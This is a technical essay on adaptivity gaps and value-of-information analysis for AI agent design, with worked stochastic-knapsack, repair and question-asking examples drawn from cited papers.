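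A gap that grows without limit may still be small in practice. *On the Adaptivity Gap of Stochastic Orienteering* (Bansal and Nagarajan, 2013) considers a worker who travels between jobs of uncertain length and has one time budget for both travel and work. Nagarajan and others had conjectured that the gap was constant, as it is when travel and work have separate budgets. The paper disproves this by showing that the gap grows at least as fast as the square root of log log *B*, where *B* is the budget. But for a budget of 2⁶⁴ minutes, which is far longer than the age of the universe, that square root is still less than 2.5 using base-2 logarithms.

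### Following a chain of records

Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica*, built a system that predicts what a software agent's action would do in a shared workspace without carrying it out. A language model makes each prediction by looking up records in the real workspace. For example, a customer's record may contain an account number, the account may show which company policy applies, and the policy may refer to an exception that decides the outcome.

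Suppose there are *D* such lookups, and each one reveals which of *K* possible records to read next. An adaptive reader follows the chain and needs at most *D* + 1 reads. A fixed plan has to choose all its records before it sees what is in any of them, and there are *K*ᴰ places where the chain could end. If the answer is β bits long and the reader may be wrong with probability at most δ, the fixed plan needs at least

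```
(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D   reads
```

With three lookups, ten possible records at each, a 20-bit answer and a 10% error rate, this comes to 850 reads, compared with four for the adaptive reader.

Li and colleagues say that this is a worst case, and they measured a much smaller difference themselves. They compared adaptive reading with a version that chose all its reads in advance, giving both a limit of six reads and roughly the same token budget. They tested two language models on eight sets of tasks, including customer service and office work. Adaptive reading raised the success rate in all 16 comparisons, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, success rose from 58% to 63% on office tasks that involved one application, and from 20% to 35% on those that involved three. The largest ratio between the two success rates in any comparison was 1.9. The gain tended to be larger on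 tasks that involved more applications, where one would expect longer chains, but the model could probably guess many of the relevant records from the start.

In all of these problems, an early result shows where to look next, and looking there is worth much more than looking anywhere else. If a designer can think of a similar result in their own task, the low bounds probably don't apply.

### Seven conditions to check

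The theorems assume that the designer *knows the probabilities*. Golovin and Krause assume this too, and say that the effect of wrong probabilities raises open problems. The condition fails if the figures are guesses, or if success rates in the logs drift from month to month. An unknown success rate makes steps dependent, because each result is evidence about the next one. Suppose there are 20 small jobs and two tools, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, and nobody knows which is which. Any fixed plan completes 10 jobs on average. A policy that tries one tool once, keeps it if it works and otherwise switches for good completes about 16. If the designer knew the success rate of each tool, a fixed plan would complete 18 on average, and adapting would gain nothing. Unknown probabilities therefore tend to raise the gap. They also remove the guarantee that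 adapting can't hurt, since a policy that relies on wrong figures may switch at the wrong time.

*Independence* is easier to check with logs of earlier runs. It fails if the result of one step helps to predict the result of another. Steps often share a cause, such as a network outage that makes every web request fail. The gap can then grow or shrink, as the boxes and the bad batch of sensors show. It may be large if a likely result would change the choice of the next step.

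The theory also assumes a *complete list of actions*. An agent that writes code or free text can take steps that are on no list, as a successful run clearly shows when it includes a step nobody had thought of. A bound for the listed steps doesn't limit how well the agent could do with the others. Unlisted steps usually favour adapting, because the agent can write a step to suit what it has just read. Occasionally they favour a fixed plan. For example, if someone discovers that a restart fixes every known fault, a plan of one restart works as well as diagnosing the fault first.

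*Diminishing returns* fail when taking one step makes another step more valuable. Typical signs are steps that achieve nothing on their own, like reading an error message, and all-or-nothing goals, where the last piece is worth more than all the earlier ones together. Both can make the gap very large. A penalty for every step can also make it very large, because it violates the related assumption that an extra step never lowers the total value.

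The theorems assume that the hidden facts are settled before the run begins and that the policy only uncovers them. Packing an item uses up space in the knapsack, but it doesn't change the size of the next item. This condition, that *the agent's actions don't alter what is uncertain*, often fails in software. Li and colleagues point out that if several trial runs share a workspace and one of them deletes a record, the others will find it missing. A designer can check for such effects by running the same read before and after an action, or by swapping two steps, and seeing whether the results change. It is hard to say in general whether these effects widen or narrow the gap. An agent that notices an unexpected side effect can correct it, which a fixed plan can't do, but an exploratory step may also cause damage that a carefully written plan would have avoided.

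The sixth condition is that *no adversary writes the observations*. It fails whenever an outsider can put text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a bug report. Ordinary errors are less of a problem. With 100 boxes, following the note is better than opening two boxes at random as long as the note is right more than 2% of the time. But an adversary can make the note always wrong, in which case a policy that follows it gets nothing, while the fixed plan still has a 2% chance of success. The best policy against such an adversary would ignore the note, so adapting would have no advantage.

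Golovin and Krause note that when an adversary chooses the hidden facts but can't falsify the observations, the number of tests a policy needs is the length of the longest path through its decision tree. In the search through 1,000 versions, that is 10 tests for the adaptive policy and 1,000 for a fixed order. The ratio is 100, about twice the ratio for the average number of tests.

Finally, the theorems compare averages, so they don't apply to a requirement such as "never delete customer data" or "finish within an hour in 99% of runs". The option to adapt still can't hurt an ideal policy designed for the requirement, but it may help more or less than it does for the average. A policy designed to maximize the average may meet the requirement less often than a fixed plan would.

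### Ratios, forecasts and gains

Even when all seven conditions hold, the adaptivity gap describes the worst case, so the gain from adapting on a particular task may be smaller. The broken service in the running example resembles the box problem, since a log file could reveal which repair will work. But one of its three possible causes has probability 0.5, so a fixed choice already succeeds half the time, and more evidence could at most double that rate.

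When a problem is adaptive submodular, Golovin and Krause's method gives an upper limit on what any adaptive policy can achieve in a particular instance. If a policy may pick *k* items, the limit is the sum of the *k* largest average values that items have on their own. In the earlier example with three sites and time to survey two, the sites are worth 5, 5 and 4 on average, so the limit is 10. The best fixed plan achieves 8, so adapting can add at most 25%, although the general bound for such problems would allow 100%. The actual gain is 0.5, or about 6%.

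Golovin and Krause expected worst-case guarantees to be loose in many applications. They tested bounds that were updated as results came in, using data from 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory and 357 traffic sensors on a California highway. These bounds were tighter than the general guarantee.

A large ratio can also go with a tiny gain. In Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's example, a policy can make any number of independent attempts to win a single prize worth 1, with a charge for each attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the charge is about 0.095. The best fixed plan makes one attempt and earns about 0.005 on average. The adaptive policy stops at the first success and earns about 0.052 on average, ten times as much. Lowering the chance of success can make the ratio arbitrarily large. But the gain here is less than 5% of the prize, and a small charge for verification would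 cancel it.

In the search through 1,000 versions, adapting saves about 490 tests. If each test takes one second, the saving is about eight minutes of computer time, and the designer may not care. If each test takes an hour, the saving is nearly three weeks.

The best adaptive policy may also be too hard to compute. Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best policy's value on large problems, even if the values simply add up. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory. A real agent on a task with a large gap may therefore gain much less than the gap suggests.

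### A worked check: repairing a software fault

Suppose an online shop has started charging some customers the wrong amount. An agent can read the logs and the code, run tests, and edit a separate copy of the program. A programmer reviews the agent's fix before it goes live.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities | Partly. The team has records of past faults, but this one may be new. | Probably raises it |
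| Independence | No. An error message can point to one file out of thousands. | Raises it, perhaps a great deal |
| Complete list of actions | No. The team can list the tests, but not every possible edit. | Usually raises it |
| Diminishing returns | No. Reading the message repairs nothing, but it makes one edit far more valuable. | Raises it |
| Actions don't alter what is uncertain | Only while the agent reads. Edits change later test results, and some tests leave data behind. | Either way |
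| No adversary writes the observations | Yes for internal logs, if they contain no customer text. No for bug reports from the public. | Lowers it, and may make adapting harmful |
| The objective is an average | Yes, as long as the review catches dangerous repairs. No if the agent can change the live shop. | Either way |

The task clearly fails the conditions on independence, the list of actions and diminishing returns, so none of the low bounds applies to it as a whole. The designer can't rule out an adaptive policy on theoretical grounds. But the check doesn't show that an open-ended agent is worth using either, and it helps to look at the parts of the task separately.

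One part of the task is finding the version that introduced the fault. Adapting is worth a factor of about 50 here, but the best policy is a rule that fits in a few lines of code: test the middle version, keep the half that contains the fault, and repeat. The rule has 1,001 possible outcomes, but a programmer can still predict exactly how it will behave. The designer can therefore get the whole gain from a workflow, without giving a language model any control over the search.

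The script depends on reliable tests. If each test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, all ten answers are right in only 60% of searches, and a single wrong answer leads to the wrong version. Running each test three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93% but takes up to 30 tests. This works only if the errors are independent. If a test is wrong because of a setting on the test machine, it will be wrong all three times. Golovin and Krause call this persistent noise, and it requires a different search method.

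Another part of the task is checking that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Suppose there is time for 20 tests, each of which covers certain features of the shop and has some chance of crashing before it gives a result. If the crashes are independent and the aim is to check as many features as possible, this is the sensor problem again, and a fixed list of tests can cover at least 63% as many features as any adaptive choice would. But if the aim is to check every feature, the task becomes a covering problem, and a script that reruns crashed tests could save a lot of time.

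The rest of the task is reading the code and writing the repair. No bound covers this part, which is also where a designer would most want an open-ended agent. The gain from adapting here depends on how much the agent can learn about the cause from the logs and tests, which the designer has to estimate for the particular system.

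## Estimating the gain with value-of-information analysis

When no general bound covers a task, a designer can still estimate how much adapting would help. An adaptive policy beats a fixed plan only by using what it observes, so the gain depends on how much each observation improves later decisions. Value-of-information analysis is the standard way to calculate that improvement. Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which applies utilities and subjective probabilities to the economics of sampling. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) traces the problem of choosing among costly observations to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

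### Perfect and sample information

Let θ be the hidden fact, such as the cause of a fault, and p(θ) its probability. U(a, θ) is the result of taking action *a* when θ is true, and *y* is what an observation shows. Three quantities matter:

```
value of acting now    V    = max_a Σ_θ p(θ) U(a,θ)

perfect information    EVPI = Σ_θ p(θ) [ max_a U(a,θ) ]  −  V

sample information     EVSI = Σ_y P(y) [ max_a Σ_θ p(θ|y) U(a,θ) ]  −  V
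```

A decision-maker who acts now must pick one action for all the possible causes, so the formula averages over causes and then takes the maximum over actions. With perfect information, the decision-maker learns the cause and then picks the best action for it, so the formula takes the maximum for each cause before averaging. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average improvement from learning the cause before acting.

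Real observations rarely reveal the hidden fact with certainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) covers a test that only shifts the probabilities from p(θ) to p(θ|y) by Bayes' rule. It can't exceed the EVPI, because someone who already knows the hidden fact has no use for evidence about it. The net value of the test is the EVSI minus the cost of the test, if both are in the same units.

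### Which repair to try

In the running example of the broken service, causes A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent can try only one repair, worth 100 if it works. The best fixed plan is to repair A, which earns 50 on average. An agent that knew the cause would earn 100. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 50, and no log file, test or question can be worth more than that.

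Now suppose a diagnostic test names the true cause with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. The table gives the probability of each combination of test result and true cause:

| Test names | Cause is A | Cause is B | Cause is C | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.45** | 0.015 | 0.01 | A |
| B | 0.025 | **0.27** | 0.01 | B |
| C | 0.025 | 0.015 | **0.18** | C |

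The best repair is always the one the test indicates, and this choice succeeds with probability 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.9. The expected value rises from 50 to 90, so the test is worth 40. Subtracting the 5 it takes to run the test leaves a net gain of 35 per run.

A weaker test names the true cause with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3:

| Test names | Cause is A | Cause is B | Cause is C | Best repair |
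|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.20** | 0.09 | 0.06 | A |
| B | **0.15** | 0.12 | 0.06 | A |
| C | **0.15** | 0.09 | 0.08 | A |

This test gives some information but has no value, because repairing A is the best choice whatever the test shows. When it indicates B, the probability of B rises from 30% to 36%, but A is still more likely, at 45%. The success rate therefore stays at 0.5.

The value stays at zero until the test can change the decision, and then it rises quickly:

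| Chance that the test names the true cause | Expected result | Value of the test | Gain at a price of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 45 |

A designer can often use this property without arithmetic, by listing the possible results of each observation an agent might make and what the agent should do after each result. If the action is the same for every result, the observation has no value for that decision.

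A short script can achieve the whole gain of 35, because the policy that produces it has a single decision point and a table that matches three test results to three repairs. The gain is therefore also not an argument for an open-ended agent.

### Observations that are valuable only together

Most agents make many observations in a row. The simplest way to choose them is to value each available observation by itself, make the best one, and repeat until none is worth making, but this one-step rule can stop too early.

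Suppose the test is unavailable, but the agent can read two files, and each read subtracts 5 from the result. One file gives the library version the program expects, and the other gives the version on the server. If the versions match, the cause is A. If they differ, it is B or C. Either version number alone is equally likely under every cause, so reading only one file has no value, and the one-step rule repairs A immediately, with an expected result of 50. Reading both files shows whether to repair A, which then always succeeds, or B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The expected result is then 80, or 70 after subtracting 10 for the two reads.

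Cases like this occur in realistic planning problems. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimization program to calculate how much each missing fact matters to a planner. It measures this as regret, on a scale from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. In one task, the planner schedules door-to-door rides for two vehicles. A 25-minute limit on each ride had a regret of 0 for a planner who knew only the written records, but 0.141 for one who also knew all the other missing facts. A rule that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 showed the opposite pattern, with a regret of 0.353 for the first planner and 0.007 for the second.

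Looking further ahead solves the problem of pairs, but the calculation soon becomes too large. Krause and Guestrin note that one-step selection, though common, has no performance guarantee in general. They also prove that computing the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. This is true even in a simple model with one hidden cause and symptoms that are independent once the cause is known. Finding the best *k* observations is harder still, even when the network of dependencies has no loops.

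Some structures have efficient exact methods. Krause and Guestrin give one for chains, such as the hourly temperatures in one room, where each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours. With several correlated sensors, the problem becomes intractable again. A log file, a test suite and a user's answers probably resemble the correlated sensors more than the chain, so designers of most agents will need an approximation.

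### A ceiling from perfect foresight

It is often easier to calculate an upper limit on the gain than the gain itself. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, do this by giving an imaginary decision-maker more information than any real one would have. In their inventory example, this decision-maker knows all future demand and costs before placing the first order. The simplest version has three steps:

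1. Draw a complete scenario at random, including every fact that a real policy would discover only later.
2. Find the best actions for that scenario with all of those facts known.
3. Repeat for many scenarios and average the results.

Apart from sampling error, no adaptive policy can beat this average, because the decision-maker with foresight could copy whatever the policy does in each scenario. Simulating any actual policy gives a lower limit, so the best policy's value lies between that limit and this average.

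This upper bound can equal the actual gain, as it does in the three-job example from the start. There are four equally likely scenarios for the lengths of jobs 1 and 3. With foresight, one can finish two jobs in three of the scenarios and one job in the fourth, for an average of 1.75. The best fixed order finishes 1.5 on average, so adapting can add at most 0.25, and the best adaptive policy adds exactly that.

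In other problems, the upper bound from perfect information is much too high. Suppose one of 100 boxes holds a prize worth 100, and a policy must open exactly two. With no clues to the prize's location, the policy earns 2 on average, and adapting doesn't help. A decision-maker with foresight opens the right box and earns 100. Balseiro and Brown (2019) point out in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* that the bound is weak whenever perfect information is very valuable.

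Brown and colleagues tighten the limit by charging the decision-maker for using foresight. The charge must not penalize any policy that lacks foresight. With the boxes, one could charge 99 for opening the box with the prize and pay out 1 for opening an empty box. A decision-maker who doesn't know where the prize is breaks even on these payments, on average. One with foresight gains 1 from any box, because the prize of 100 comes with a charge of 99 and an empty box pays 1. Opening two boxes earns 2, so the limit falls from 100 to the true value of 2.

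An ideal penalty for using future information always makes the upper bound exact, but finding it generally requires knowing the value of the best policy, so in practice one uses an approximation. Balseiro and Brown derive both a policy and its penalty from the same estimate of future value. They prove that the policy approaches the optimum in certain large instances of the stochastic knapsack, job scheduling on parallel machines and a search problem. The penalty is sometimes unnecessary. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reports that the bound without a penalty was simple to compute and could be quite effective in a model of ride-sharing.

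For a software agent, past incidents can serve as the scenarios. Suppose a team goes through 200 old faults and works out the best response to each, knowing what the cause turned out to be. If those responses would have earned 58 on average and the fixed plan 50, an adaptive agent could add about 8 at most. If verification would cost 10 per run, the team can reject the adaptive agent without further analysis. This limit holds only if the team really finds the best response to each fault. An agent that could write a repair nobody on the team thought of might add more than 8.

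### When an observation does harm

An ideal decision-maker acting alone can always ignore a free observation, but a real agent might act on one it should ignore. Suppose an agent runs the weaker test from the example and always repairs whatever cause the test indicates. It succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 50% without the test, so the test is worth −10 to this agent before subtracting its price.

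*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) defines the value of evidence relative to the agent that will use it. In the formula for the expected value of sample information (EVSI), this means replacing the result of the *best* action after each observation with the result of the action the agent would choose. Under this definition, an observation can be worth more than its content would suggest. For example, sorting a log by time adds no facts, so it has no value for an ideal reader, but it may help a language model notice which error came first.

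Language models have particular difficulty with surplus information. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *CaRT* that extra text in a model's context can lead it to fix on irrelevant details. The theorem that extra information can't hurt assumes an ideal decision-maker, so it may not hold when a designer adds a log file to a model's prompt.

Information can also harm an ideal decision-maker when someone else reacts to the decision-maker having it. Suppose two companies book time on a shared computer. The day slot is worth 10 to each company and the night slot 4, but if both book the same slot, neither gets anything. If the first company's system always books the day slot without checking, and the second company knows this, the second company does best to book the night slot, and the first earns 10. If the first company instead installs an agent that checks the bookings and avoids clashes,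 the second company can book the day slot first. The agent's best choice is then the night slot, so the first company earns 4, which is 6 less than it earned without checking.

This effect depends on the other side knowing which design the company uses. An observation can also change what it measures. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan note that questioning another agent may change how that agent behaves. The value-of-information formulas and the theorems on adaptivity gaps assume that observations don't have this effect.

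### Agents that weigh up each question

Asking the user a question suits the theory well, since the answer may change what the agent does and each question takes some of the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the EVSI calculation into a language-model agent. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes a few questions and predicts the likely answers. It then re-estimates the probabilities assuming each answer in turn. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question is worth the user's time.

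One of their tests combined two guessing games. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. The combined scores below are for GPT-4.1 and correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, minus the cost of the questions:

| Method | Each question costs 0.01 | Each question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
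| Ask nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always ask 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always ask 20 (10 for the diagnosis) | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until the model is 90% confident | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

When the penalty per question was small, always asking 20 questions did slightly better than calculating their value. When the penalty was larger, the calculation beat the best fixed number of questions by 0.77, or about 9%. This comparison somewhat favours the fixed numbers, because the best one for each penalty can only be identified from the results, whereas the value-of-information method needed no such tuning. By Dong and colleagues' count, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

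However, asking nothing is the only fixed plan in the table. Even an agent that always asks 20 questions chooses each one after reading the earlier answers. The differences between the other rows therefore mainly show what an agent gains by choosing when to stop. They don't show the value of adapting the questions, which is probably much larger in a guessing game.

The calculation takes the stakes into account, which a confidence threshold can't do. In one example, the agent stopped after eight questions and identified the animal correctly. It was only 55% confident, but another question was worth no more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it. In a medical case, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The threshold method would have stopped there, but the estimated value of another question was still 0.70, so the agent continued and reached the right diagnosis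 after thirteen. In the same case, the first two questions had estimated values of 0.6 and 0.34, and the third had a value of 2.15. With a higher penalty per question, a one-step rule could have stopped just before the most useful question.

The method did worst when the penalty for asking questions was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, the method should do no worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions.

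### Finding the facts that matter

Tang and colleagues tested whether newer models ask about the right things when they don't calculate values explicitly. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as delivery routes, staff rosters and flight schedules. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. A simulated operator knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects. Some missing facts change the best plan, and many of these have a "twin", a fact that sounds just as important but doesn't change it.

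To measure the value of a fact without assigning it a probability, Tang and colleagues use minimax regret:

```
regret of fact h  =  min over plans x of  max { loss of x if h is false,

loss of x if h is true }
```

The regret is the loss that remains possible under the safest plan when the agent doesn't know whether *h* holds. It is zero if the same plan is best whether or not *h* holds. In a task about blending sweets, the records had out-of-date prices for two syrups. Correcting either price lowered the expected profit, but only the maltose syrup price changed the best blend. The glucose syrup price therefore had a regret of zero once the other facts were known.

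When four models had all the facts from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for the missing facts, 58% to 98% were. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 with all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask. The difference of 0.57 is the value it failed to obtain by asking.

The models hardly distinguished useful facts from useless ones. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of their useless twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions would not have helped much unless the questions were better.

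The rules make the benchmark harder than many real conversations, because the operator doesn't answer general questions such as "Are there any other constraints?" A real dispatcher might reply with the important facts. But many systems that agents use, such as databases, also respond only to specific queries.

A designer can easily repeat the benchmark's comparison on other tasks by running an agent once with the relevant facts in its prompt and once without them. If the results are about the same, finding those facts has little value for this agent, so there is no reason to build a design that looks for them.

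### Learning when to stop

Liu, Qu and colleagues trained a model to recognize when it has enough information. They started with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question, a separate model attempted a diagnosis 50 times, and they used its success rate to measure how much the conversation had revealed so far. They then looked for single questions that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. For each one, they made a second version of the conversation in which a less useful question replaced the last one and the success rate stayed below 30%. The model learned to stop asking questions in the first version and keep asking in the second.

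The pairs matter because a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. In effect, it learned to ask a fixed number of questions. On new cases similar to the training data, the model trained on pairs had a higher diagnostic success rate than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did about as well as the fixed rule. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, those two models did worse than the fixed rule, while the model trained on pairs kept a smaller advantage.

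In another test, models saw 102 conversations, half of which lacked the crucial answer, and had to decide whether each contained enough information for a diagnosis. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85%. Training on pairs with written explanations, which is the full CaRT method, raised it to only 66%, though further analysis suggested that what this version learned might generalize better. The model had just 3 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current frontier models. More generally, an agent can appear to adapt while following something close to a fixed schedule.

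### Where the probabilities come from

The formulas need a probability for each hidden fact and for each possible result of an observation. Designers can take these from logs, expert judgement, simulations or the language model itself. Errors from any of these sources carry over into the estimated gain and can change its sign.

Suppose the designer in the running example believes the original figures, expects the 90% test to add 40, and builds an agent that always follows the test. The table shows what the agent would really add to the best fixed plan, before the price of the test:

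| What is actually true | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's figures are right | 40 | 40 |
| The test names the true cause only 60% of the time | 40 | 10 |
| The test names the true cause only 40% of the time | 40 | −10 |
| The test is as good as expected, but 95% of faults have cause A | 40 | −5 |

In the last case, the test is excellent but the designer hardly needs it, because always repairing A succeeds 95% of the time and following the test succeeds only 90%.

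Each source has its own weakness. Logs cover only past faults, which may be few. A simulated user may be more helpful than a real one. Tang and colleagues found that after seeing a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. An estimate based on that simulator would overstate how much an agent learns from each rejected plan. Dong and colleagues found that language models' own probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes would matter more.

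Choosing among several estimates introduces a further bias. If an agent estimates the value of five questions and asks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to pick a question it has overrated. Even if none of the five is worth asking, one estimate may be high enough by chance to make the agent continue. This may partly explain why Dong and colleagues' agent asked too much when questions were expensive.

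The analysis also covers only the observations that someone has thought of. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan point out that a value-of-information rule ranks only the available ways of gathering evidence and can't add a missing one. If an agent can only search and retrieve documents, the rule will never select an experiment.

However, a designer may not need precise figures to decide. Suppose the log contains only 20 past faults, 10 of which had cause A. The true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, but even at 70%, the 90% test would be worth 20, four times its price. An agent that follows the test succeeds 90% of the time whatever the mix of causes. With the test priced at 5, the agent therefore beats the fixed plan unless one cause accounts for 85% or more of faults, which the designer can check with a fairly short log.

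## Allowing only a few decision points

In the running example, the agent runs one test and then picks one of three repairs, so it gets the whole gain from adapting at a single decision point. Few tasks are that simple, but a designer can still let the agent look at its results once or a few times and fix its actions between those points in advance. For some of the problems discussed above, theorists have worked out how much of a fully adaptive policy's reward such a design keeps.

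### Splitting the gap in two

Barak and Talgam-Cohen write A*ₖ*(*I*) for the expected value of the best policy that makes at most *k* looks on instance *I*. As before, *k* = 0 means a fixed plan and *k* = *n* means full adaptivity. They then define two worst-case ratios:

```
what k looks add to a fixed plan       =  sup  A_k(I) / A_0(I)
what full adaptivity adds to k looks   =  sup  A_n(I) / A_k(I)
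```

On any one instance, the product of the two ratios is the ratio between full adaptivity and the best fixed plan. The two ratios may reach their worst cases on different instances, so the product of their worst-case values is at least the adaptivity gap. Dividing a lower bound on the gap by an upper bound on the first worst-case ratio therefore gives a lower bound on the second.

### One look at the knapsack

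Their main results concern the version of the knapsack problem in which overflowing loses everything. Suppose item A is worth 1 and takes up either 0.3 or 0.5 of the space, with equal probability. Item B is also worth 1 and always takes up 0.7. Packing either item alone earns 1. Packing both without checking the space left after A earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 1. A policy that packs A, checks how much space is left, and adds B only if it fits earns 1.5 on average.

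A third item raises the ratio. Let A take up 0.3 with probability 1/2, and 0.4 or 0.5 with probability 1/4 each. Item C is worth 1/3 and takes up 0.6. A and C fit together three quarters of the time, so packing both earns 1 on average, and still no fixed plan does better. The policy with one look now earns 2, 4/3 or 1, depending on A, for an average of 1.58. With more and more in-between items like C, the average approaches 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that one look never multiplies the value by more than 1 + ln 2.

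The logarithm comes from a short calculation. Suppose the first item always fits, and both it and the best fixed plan are worth 1. Line up all the possible runs from the one with the most room left to the one with the least, and let *t* be a run's position on a scale from 0 to 1. An item of value *v* that fits at position *t* also fits at every earlier position, so a fixed plan that always packed it second would earn at least (1 + *v*)*t*. No fixed plan earns more than 1, so *v* is at most 1/*t* − 1. It is also at most 1, because a fixed plan could pack that item alone. On average, the look therefore adds at most

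```
1/2 × 1  +  ∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (1/t − 1) dt  =  1/2 + (ln 2 − 1/2)  =  ln 2
```

The general proof treats everything that a policy packs between two looks as one big item, which brings every instance close to this form.

### What one look leaves on the table

The adaptivity gap for this knapsack is at least 2. On some instances, a fully adaptive policy therefore earns about 18% more than the best policy with one look (2/1.69 ≈ 1.18).

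The items behind the lower bound of 2 give an even higher figure. Each is worth 1 and, apart from the last, is equally likely to take up almost no space or almost all of it. The exact sizes are such that, in the right order, the next item fits if all the earlier ones were small and overflows if any was large. A fully adaptive policy packs until an item turns out large and then stops, which earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or nearly 2. A fixed plan of *m* items needs all but the last to be small, so it earns *m*/2^(*m*−1), which is never more than 1. With *k* looks, the best policy looks after each of the first *k* items and, if they were all small, packs one more:

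| Looks allowed | Expected value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.875 | 88% |
| No limit | 2 | 100% |

In this example, full adaptivity yields a third more than one look, which raises the lower bound on the worst-case ratio from 1.18 to 1.33. But the first look provides half of the gain from full adaptivity, and each further look adds half of what remains.

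One look does less well in the example that opens Barak and Talgam-Cohen's paper. The example has thousands of identical items, each worth, say, 0.001. Each item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the whole knapsack and otherwise takes up no space. The paper puts the value of the best adaptive policy at 1 + 1/e, or 1.37, and its chance of overflowing at 37%. Both figures are too high because the calculation counts every item the policy selects, including those lost in an overflow.

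The best adaptive policy packs until one item fills the knapsack. If it has packed fewer than 1,000 items by then, it continues to 1,000, because up to that point another item adds more on average than it puts at risk. This policy earns 3/e, or about 1.10, and overflows 26% of the time. The best fixed plan packs 1,618 items and earns 0.84. If a policy can check the knapsack only once, the best one packs about 1,300 items, checks, and packs about 860 more only if the knapsack is still empty. It earns 0.92, which captures about a third of the possible gain over the fixed plan. The knapsack can fill up at any time, so no single time to check is clearly best.

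### Guarantees for several looks

Those figures compare the best possible policies. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also give policies that a designer can compute. Full adaptivity earns at most 8.47 times as much as their fixed plan and at most 8.26 times as much as their policy with one look. The factor falls to about 6.44 with a constant number of looks, meaning a number that depends on how close to 6.44 the designer wants to get but not on the number of items.

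When all the items are small, the policy is simple enough to write as a script:

1. Sort the items by value per unit of mean size.
2. Pack a block of items whose mean sizes add up to 1/(*k* + 2) of the space that is left.
3. Look at how much space remains, and go back to step 2. Stop after *k* + 1 blocks.

For very small items, the guarantee with *k* looks is 2((*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1))^(*k*+2), which is 8 with no looks, 6.75 with one, 6.3 with two, and never below 5.44. For large items, a knapsack is almost certain to be full after a limited number of steps, so looks beyond that number hardly matter. All of these factors are upper bounds on the loss. One look improves the proven bound from 8 to 6.75, but the policy's actual earnings may rise by more or less than that.

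### Limiting the kind of decision

A designer can also allow many decision points but restrict what happens at each one. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach for jobs that cost something to run even if they miss the deadline.

Suppose each job costs 10 to run and pays 11 if it finishes in time. Nine times out of ten a job takes almost no time, and otherwise it takes exactly the rest of the day. After that, any further job loses 10. In a fixed plan, a second job would earn 1 with probability 0.9 and lose 10 with probability 0.1, an average of −0.1, so the best fixed plan runs one job and earns 1. A policy that can stop when the day is full runs ten jobs and earns 10 on average.

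The gap is at most 4 for the ordinary knapsack, which has no costs. Barak and colleagues prove that with costs, the gap grows in proportion to the highest ratio of cost to profit among the jobs, which is 10 in this example. If the policy keeps a fixed order but can stop, the gap grows only in proportion to the square root of that ratio. If it keeps a fixed order but skips each job when the time left is below that job's threshold, the gap is at most a constant.

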